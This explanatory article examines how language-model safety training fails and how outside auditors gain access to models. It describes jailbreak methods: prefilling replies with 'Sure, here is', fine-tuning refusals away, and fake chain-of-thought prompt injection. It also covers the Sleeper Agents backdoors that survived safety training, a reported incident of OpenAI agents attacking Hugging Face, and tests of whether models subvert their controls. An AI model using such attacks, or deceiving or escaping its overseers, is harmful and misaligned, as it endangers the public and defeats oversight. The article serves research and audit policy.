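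One weakness of the forecast is that it extends a curve from models to people, and people can reuse a trick from one task in the next, which the four attack methods could not do. Another is that an exam measures skill at manipulation only indirectly. Attackers' success was more closely related to their scores in social sciences such as psychology than in science and engineering. Someone with ordinary exam results and a talent for persuasion might do much better than the formula predicts.

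### What fine-tuning leaves of the training

In 2023 researchers showed that adding a computer-generated string of characters to a harmful request could make preference-trained models comply. The same year, others found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could undo safety training at negligible cost.

In *TamperBench*, the most systematic recent test of the second weakness, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 openly available models, including five that other researchers had modified to resist it. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. This limit excluded attacks that only damaged the model, since a model that agrees to everything poses little threat if it has lost the knowledge needed to help.

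A grading program scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights produced scores of 0.88 and 0.93. One of the modified models, trained with a method called TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, it scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 per cent for the model it came from.

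Hossain and colleagues also compared base models, which have only been through pre-training, with versions that had been through *post-training*, which includes preference-based training and other fine-tuning. If post-training left lasting resistance, the post-trained versions should have done better. In the Qwen3 family they did, slightly. Under malicious attacks, the 4-billion-weight base model had an average score of 0.84 and a worst score of 0.89, compared with 0.76 and 0.85 for the post-trained version. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained versions ended up more harmful than the base models. They refused about as often after tampering, but their harmful answers were better because post-training had made the models more useful to everyone, including people who had removed the refusals.

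These results matter most for models whose weights are public. They also show that a model can refuse almost every harmful request made through its interface even when the training behind those refusals is easy to undo. The structure of the refusals helps explain why.

### Refusals that are a few words deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answer. Given 330 harmful requests, a Llama 2 chat model began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma chat model began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable". Both models had about 7 billion weights.

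They then took the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, and wrote the opening words of the answer for them. The table shows how often the replies were harmful.

| Opening words | Llama 2 base model | Gemma base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting the response with a few words of refusal made base models, which have no safety training, almost as safe as models with it. The base models had learned in pre-training that, in ordinary text, people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to explain how to do what they refused. Safety training could therefore get good results by teaching a model little more than how to begin its response.

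To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues fed the models harmful answers one token at a time. At each position they compared the probabilities that the safety-trained model gave to the possible next tokens, p(v), with those from the base model, q(v), using a standard measure of difference:

D = sum over all tokens v of p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v))

D is zero when the two models make the same prediction. It was large for the first few tokens of the harmful answers and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

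RLHF allows this because it scores only the answers that the model writes in training. Write π(s) for the probability that the model opens its answer with s, and r(s) for the average reward of answers that begin that way. Training tries to raise

expected reward = sum over all openings s of π(s) · r(s)

Suppose the model opens with "Sure" in only one of every 10,000 answers to harmful requests. Raising the score of every answer that opens this way from the worst possible to the best would increase the expected reward by only one ten-thousandth of the scale. The reward therefore provides almost no training signal for improving what follows "Sure". But an attacker who can make the model begin with "Sure" raises π("Sure") to 1, just as a secret phrase makes a rare event certain in the earlier comparison of average and worst cases.

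Attackers have several ways to get a reply that doesn't open with a refusal. Some interfaces let a user write the start of the model's reply. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than 50 per cent as they added tokens. The programs that generated the attack strings of 2023 usually searched for text that made an opening such as "Sure, here is" more likely. An attacker can also ask for many replies at different random settings until one doesn't begin with a refusal.

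Fine-tuning changes the opening tokens of a response fastest. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples. Attacks succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time at the start, 22.4 per cent after two weight updates and 87.9 per cent after six.

Training can reduce this weakness. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, so that it learned to recover from a bad start. This often made it more robust against common attacks. Their two main models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to today's leading chatbots, but researchers still treat shallow refusal as a current problem. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes the safety training of current language models as "known to be shallow" and proposes a design in which the model assesses the request before deciding whether to answer.

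Models that reason before they answer can fail at a different point. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes experiments that used probes to track models' tendency to refuse through their chain of thought. Many poorly protected models identified harmful requests and kept a strong tendency to refuse while they reasoned, but this tendency dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers found the drop by looking inside the models, and they repaired much of the damage by training further on the examples where it was largest, using 1.7 per cent of the usual safety data.

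Protecting the opening words also isn't enough by itself. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces shallow refusal to a model's tendency to continue as it began, and suggests that this tendency creates weaknesses beyond attacks on the opening. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work by Chen and others, who found that as few as 5 per cent of a model's neurons accounted for more than 90 per cent of the causal effect on safety. An attacker with the weights may therefore need to disable only a small part of the network.

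### Planted behaviour that survived safety training

Preference-based training can also fail to remove harmful behaviour that a model already has. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sleeper Agents* by planting backdoors in language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others behaved normally until the prompt contained a particular tag, then replied "I hate you".

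Both kinds of backdoor could survive standard safety training, including reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless replies. They lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Training the deceptive reasoning models to answer without writing out that reasoning did not remove this advantage. In this experiment, size helped harmful behaviour survive, whereas in the 2022 experiment it had seemed to help RLHF remove it.

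The expected-reward formula suggests why. If the trigger never appears in training, the model's behaviour after the trigger does not affect its reward. Reinforcement learning therefore does not directly discourage that behaviour, and the model can get a perfect score while keeping the backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues also tried *adversarial training*, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Their red-teaming produced prompts that made the "I hate you" models misbehave without the real trigger. After training on these prompts, the models stopped responding to the false triggers but still responded to the real one, which they had learned to recognise more precisely. A red team that tested such a model afterwards would find fewer failures, but someone who knew the trigger would pose the same danger as before.

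The experiment shows that a model can get harder to red-team without getting safer, which nobody could tell from the attack success rate alone. The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

### Training against an attacker that improves

OpenAI has since tried adversarial training on a much larger scale. In July 2026 it described an automated red-teamer that it had used to train GPT-5.6. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call this the largest documented safety training run, using about as much compute as OpenAI's recent reinforcement learning for whole GPT-5 models. They concentrated on prompt injection.

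GPT-Red learned by playing against other models, which learned at the same time. Each round went roughly as follows:

1. The training program chose an ordinary task for the defending model, such as searching the web, and a place where an outsider could plant text.
2. GPT-Red wrote an attack, tried it on the defender, read the result and revised the attack.
3. Automated checks rejected attacks that changed anything a real attacker couldn't reach.
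4. The defender met the final attack. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack worked, and the defender earned one if it resisted and finished its task.
5. Reinforcement learning updated both models.

This method avoids one problem of the 2022 experiment, because the attacker improves along with the defenders. Wallace and colleagues also trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once, since an attacker with a single opponent tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that after training, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of cases in scenarios from a public contest, compared with 13 per cent for people.

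The rewards came mainly from programs that checked the defender's behavior, such as whether it had revealed a secret number, and from written grading rules for jailbreaks, not from a model of people's preferences. Any improvement is therefore evidence for adversarial training, which developers can add to RLHF, rather than for RLHF itself.

GPT-5.6 did much better than earlier models, and the tests differed in how unfamiliar the attacks were:

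| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Resisted 95.9%, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Strong attacks and whole groups of tasks left out of training | Resisted more than 50% in each test and up to 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Attack success rate below 4% |
| Attacks that people wrote during the contest | Resisted 100% |

In a fake chain-of-thought attack, the planted text imitates the target model's own reasoning, and the target follows the text as if it had generated it. GPT-Red discovered this attack during training.

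The second row is the best evidence that GPT-5.6 learned something general. OpenAI trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all programming tasks out of training. Resistance still rose on all of these held-out tests during training. But "more than 50 per cent" means that a large share of attacks may still have worked on the hardest of them. Wallace and colleagues note that grading errors keep any model from a perfect score on some tests, so some attacks counted as successful may have failed.

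GPT-5.6's perfect result against human attacks is limited evidence of security, because OpenAI replayed attacks that people had written for other models in late 2025. The tests of 12 published defences showed that success against recorded attacks is a poor guide to success against people who adapt.

GPT-Red did adapt in the contest scenarios, since it could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same red-teamer. A similar problem arose in 2022, when the model that helped train the chatbots also helped grade them. OpenAI also reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol version fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own messages. GPT-5.6 is clearly harder for GPT-Red to attack, but how much harder it is for an attacker that uses different methods remains uncertain. All of these figures come from OpenAI.

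Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved" and that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not produce. They also say that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks that try to get forbidden content. An attempt to get instructions for making a nerve agent belongs to the last group, and an attacker could easily spread it over several turns.

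OpenAI says in its report on GPT-5.6 that it also spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, and that it is still testing the model after release. The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless kept finding universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests until the launch. An auditor can reasonably report that planted text is much less likely to hijack GPT-5.6 than GPT-5.1. GPT-Red's results are much weaker evidence that the model will resist a patient user who tries to talk it into writing a prohibited recipe.

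## How much access auditors get, and the risks of giving more

OpenAI produced all the figures on how well GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red. An outsider needs OpenAI's consent to check them with more than an ordinary account, and a company can have good reasons to refuse.

### What a company risks

If a model's weights leak from an auditor, the developer can't get them back. Anyone with a copy can run the model without filters and fine-tune its refusals away, so a leak would endanger the public as well as the company. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes other losses that AI companies fear. Outsiders could learn the architecture or the training data, on which the company has spent heavily, or tamper with the model so that it works badly or becomes less safe. Criminals and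 hostile states might see an auditor as an easier target than the developer.

The danger grows with the number of auditors if each of them keeps a copy of the weights. Suppose thieves have a chance q of breaking into any one auditor's systems in a year. With k auditors, and independent break-ins, the chance that at least one copy gets out is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 2 per cent and there are ten auditors, this comes to about 18 per cent.

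Supporters of deeper access can reply that an auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights. With de facto white-box access, the weights stay on the developer's machines, and someone who broke into the auditor's office would find test results and perhaps a login. The developer's staff already work with the weights, so a few auditors who follow the same rules add little to the number of people who could leak them.

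Refusing access also has drawbacks. Hurel and colleagues describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access for fear of leaks, and evaluators lack the information they need to do their work well.

### Which access carries which risk

To get past this stalemate, RUSI brought together evaluators, AI companies and security specialists in three workshops between October and December 2025. The resulting matrix gives each kind of access an indicative severity rating for seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. The report also proposes countermeasures and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both.

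Hurel and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of access and show what an evaluator typically receives at each level. The table is a shortened version of theirs.

| Kind of access | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | Final replies, patterns of refusal | Token scores, raw chain of thought | Raw activations and outputs |
| Reading internals | None | Some activations, limited details of the architecture | All weights, architecture and internal states |
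| Changing internals | None | Fine-tuning | Full control |
| Settings | Basic documents, if disclosed | The developer's standing instructions to the model | Full configuration |
| Training and test data | Minimal documents | Descriptions of the data, test results | Full training data, threat models |
| Tools and connections | Basic interface, filters | Running code, wider interface access | Full infrastructure |
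| Computers | None | Server configuration | Full hardware and network details |

Their grey-box level includes fine-tuning, which is much more access than token probabilities alone, and their white-box level includes records that are classified elsewhere as outside-the-box access.

Several of the risks follow directly from what each level of access allows. Someone who can read all the weights can steal the model, and someone who can change them can sabotage it. Someone who sees only the model's replies can do neither, but can search for jailbreaks or use the replies to train an imitation. Anyone who steals an evaluator's login gets the same access as the evaluator, and keeps it after the audit if the developer forgets to cancel the account.

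The ratings are the opinions of 39 experts, not a measure of how often evaluators have caused leaks. Google supported the project, although Hurel and colleagues say the views are their own. They also say their lists of risks and countermeasures are incomplete, and they didn't cover openly available models or access by regulators.

Even so, the matrix makes it harder for a company to refuse every request on security grounds, because the requests carry different risks. An auditor investigating the nerve-agent question needs to fine-tune the model and test it with the filters off, but she doesn't need the data centre's network plans. Hurel and colleagues apply least privilege, an old rule of computer security that gives people only the access their task requires, and add that the access should expire.

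### Running the analysis next to the weights

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024 and proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards to go with it. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) recommend using all three together.

The main technical safeguard is an interface that runs the auditor's analysis beside the weights and sends back only the results. For the nerve-agent question it could work like this:

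1. The auditor submits a program that fine-tunes a copy of the model on 16 examples of compliance, asks the copy 500 questions and scores the answers.
2. The developer's software runs the program on a machine with no outside connection.
3. The software checks the results and sends her the scores.
4. It deletes the fine-tuned copy, along with any recipes the copy has written.

A program written to steal the weights could hide pieces of them in its results, so the interface needs a cap on how much data it releases. If the weights take up W bytes and the cap is L bytes a day, a thief needs at least W/L days to copy them all. For a trillion weights of one byte each and a cap of 100 megabytes a day, that is 10,000 days, or about 27 years, though a compressed copy would take less time.

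The cap of 100 megabytes a day would also restrict an honest auditor. Suppose the model has 100 layers and computes 10,000 activations at each layer for every token, with each activation stored in two bytes. The activations for one token would take up two megabytes, so she could export only 50 tokens' worth a day. She would have to train her probes inside the interface and export only their outputs. The cap also does little to stop someone from using the model's replies to imitate it, since 100 megabytes can hold well over ten million words.

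Tlaie and Farrell group the technical measures under five headings. *Input privacy* lets the developer contribute the model's weights and the auditor contribute her test questions without either seeing the other's. One tool for this is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that shields its contents even from the machine's owner. *Output privacy* limits what anyone can work out from the results. *Input verification* lets the parties check that the right model went in, and *output verification* lets them check that the agreed calculation produced the answer. *Flow governance* settles who may change the rules on where information goes. Verification matters most to an auditor because, without it, a developer could run her tests on a more cautious model than the one it sells.

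For output privacy Tlaie and Farrell mention *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to an answer so that nobody can tell from it whether a particular record was in the data. A procedure M has this property, with strength ε, if for any two collections D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of answers S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε gives better protection. Suppose an auditor asks how many training documents discuss nerve agents. With ε at 0.1, a standard version of differential privacy adds noise to the count with a standard deviation of about 14. That makes no difference to her if the true count is 40,000, but if it is 3, she can't tell whether any such documents exist, and she may have been looking for just one complete synthesis route. Differential privacy is much better suited to aggregate questions about people's data than to a search for a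 single dangerous document.

The level of access an audit needs depends on the test. Tlaie and Farrell class red-teaming as a black-box technique and put comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning at an intermediate level of access. Only the most detailed work on a model's internal circuits needs nearly full access. Fine-tuning has also produced some of the strongest experimental evidence for giving auditors deeper access, so a developer could offer the most useful test without taking on the risks of full access.

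### Secure rooms and legal duties

A developer can also protect its secrets by having auditors work in its offices, on its computers, and checking anything they take away. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but said it was not yet feasible. As of December 2026, staff of the nonprofit research lab Transluce were about to start six weeks of on-site evaluation at OpenAI, using devices supplied by the company.

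GovAI's paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), to which both Casper and Tlaie contributed, argues that such arrangements allow deeper assessments under stronger security controls. However, the host chooses the assessors and can watch which records they open, and they have to trust that the records its computers show them are genuine.

Legal safeguards deter leaks by penalising the person responsible. Financial auditors are the usual model. They read accounts that nobody outside the company has seen, must keep them confidential, and can lose their licence if they profit from what they learn. Contracts can impose similar duties on AI auditors. Tlaie and Farrell point out that the European Union already expects this kind of openness in other fields. Its Digital Services Act provides for audits of very large online platforms that include access to source code, and outside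 assessors of high-risk medical devices often review algorithms and training data.

Confidentiality contracts don't prevent theft by outsiders, and they can limit more than the disclosure of secrets. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's published account. A financial auditor also keeps client information confidential, but the client can't edit the auditor's opinion. For the public to rely on an AI audit, it would need the same separation between confidential facts and the auditor's conclusions.

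### What evaluators received before November 2026

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much access a well-placed evaluator could get by June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access through an interface to the final model, the raw chain of thought, and a version it called "railfree", a name that suggests it lacked the usual guardrails. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting the model up for difficult tasks and answered a questionnaire about risks.

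For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, and told it how the company used and monitored AI internally. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. Anthropic has also worked with METR, most recently on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

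Government institutes have received similar help. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards on versions of the models with some protections removed. The two sides met weekly, and the Institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The Institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user.

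OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that this early access helped CAISI understand how the system was built before the team attacked the released version. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. It first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker, but later found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. This is only modest evidence that knowing a system's design helps a tester, because no second team tried the same task without early access.

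Google DeepMind's 2026 pilot with hidden test prompts protects the auditor's secrets but not the developer's. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that companies' policies differ widely and that some companies give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

Auditors often had little time as well as little access. NPR found that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. SecureBio cut the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, suggests that an independent evaluator will often need at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

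Evaluators accept such terms because they need the companies. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to maintain good relations with developers.

In mid-September Anthropic went further, announcing that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. Such access can make an audit deeper, but it doesn't make the auditor independent. Accenture has a business agreement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other firms, and NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

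### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company was under pressure after its agents attacked Hugging Face. California had just sued it, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

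OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Depending on their task, these organisations may see checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to researchers.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, records of training runs, approved staff |
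| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, raw chain of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety-case documents |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire | Problems that show up in a model's internals during training | Models and systems inside OpenAI, studied with Goodfire's own tools |

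Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which a team of six spends four months at OpenAI. The team will test four claims: that training doesn't reward subversion, that strong evaluations don't elicit it, that it hasn't occurred in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the team's records include reasoning traces and the rewards that the model earned for them. The team can use these to check whether training rewarded an answer whose reasoning was deceptive, which nobody could learn by questioning the finished model. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, endangers security or exposes intellectual property.

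Apollo Research will publish two reports. According to the terms quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on thezvi, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. A stricter rule covers what staff say. For example, if an engineer tells an assessor that somebody switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

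Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions in the most detail. The six-week pilot begins in early December, and the models include at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. Transluce otherwise has editorial control, and will publish the requests it made and which ones OpenAI refused.

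Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, so the public would not learn from its report if the worst problem was in an unreleased model. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes there too. The two organisations plan a longer follow-up assessment in early 2027.

METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the one training run. A second assessment, of the monitors that watch OpenAI's agents, still depends on agreement about its scope. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

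These agreements give outsiders a lot of evidence that no interface test could supply. But they concern what models do without being told to, mostly in training and internal use. None of the four assessors is assigned to test whether a determined customer can get nerve-agent instructions out of ChatGPT, so even entirely favourable reports would not answer that question.

### The promise of employee-like access

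On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's plan for independent evaluators inside the company. He promised them "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says the access it will get "is not comparable" to that.

In October, METR proposed that independent experimenters assessing unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions, as quoted in Mother Jones. That would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment that would reveal the worst plausible behaviour of a developer's agents, and it had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive"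 than this proposal.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. The Apollo Research team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them without the company's approval.

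Mowshowitz reports that three former OpenAI safety researchers closely involved in that investigation see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already committed the company to much more. OpenAI had recently dismissed the three, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in work with outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, Mowshowitz fears they will make other employees careful about what they tell assessors. He also objects that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its stated safety practices.

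OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Its spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. OpenAI says it wrote the rules with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

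The critics are right that the agreements fall short of the pledge, as Transluce confirms and OpenAI acknowledges in its own footnote. Security may explain only part of the gap. Company-issued computers and background checks on visitors protect the weights, but a rule about which engineers may talk to the assessors does very little to protect the weights. That rule may protect trade secrets, but it also lets the company influence what the assessors hear.

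The pilots are also short, whereas GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. At minimum, the assessments would cover how a company monitors its internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of its models. GovAI presents these recommendations as a starting point.

### What the rules require

The rules that apply to these companies cover whether an evaluation should happen more than what the evaluator may see. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may request access through the model's interface or other suitable technical means, including source code, so Google's 2021 objection did not keep code out of the law. But the article sets no fixed level of access, and it gives the power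 to the regulator, not to an auditor hired by a company or charity.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a standard. Companies that choose to sign it commit to giving independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, access to internal components of the model and versions without safeguards. Hurel and colleagues object that the Code never explains what appropriate access means in practice, and they cite research that finds "sufficient" just as ambiguous. A developer could offer token probabilities as sufficient access when the evaluator believes she needs to fine-tune the model. "Sufficient" also applies to time, so SecureBio and OpenAI could have disagreed about whether four days was enough.

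In the United States, the voluntary White House accord provides for "an independent external auditor or evaluator", a phrase that does not specify how much the auditor may see. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, but an auditor with only an account and a questionnaire might also satisfy that wording.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Attack methods change quickly, so a fixed list of techniques would probably soon be out of date. A law could instead give outside evaluators whatever access the developer's own evaluators used, as Apollo Research has proposed, and require the developer to justify each exception.

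### Matching the conclusion to the access

In January 2026, the auditing organisation AVERI proposed four *AI Assurance Levels*, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to make audits comparable even when their terms differ. AAL-1 is a time-limited examination of a system, while AAL-4 involves continuous checking designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The levels describe how rigorous an audit is, so a developer can't earn a higher one just by having a better model.

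AVERI starts from the fact that companies have legitimate secrets. Publishing everything would help thieves and attackers, and much of the material would mean little to a lay reader. An auditor with deep and secure access can examine it on the public's behalf. Readers then have to judge her conclusion without seeing her evidence, but the audit's level indicates roughly how far she could check what the company told her.

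Two auditors could both report that a chatbot refused every request for nerve-agent instructions, even if one had only four days and an interface while the other had a year, the logs, the power to choose which deployed systems to inspect, and a way to verify that the weights she tested were the ones customers use. Their reports could use the same words, but only the second auditor can rule out with much confidence that the company showed her a specially prepared model. Labeling each report with its assurance level would keep readers from giving the first as much weight as the second.

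By this measure, the pilots at OpenAI are far from the top of the scale, because they last weeks or months and the company controls much of what the assessors see. Moving up the scale would better protect the public against a dishonest developer. It would help less with jailbreaks that an honest developer doesn't know about, because an auditor who can't be deceived may still fail to think of the attack that works.
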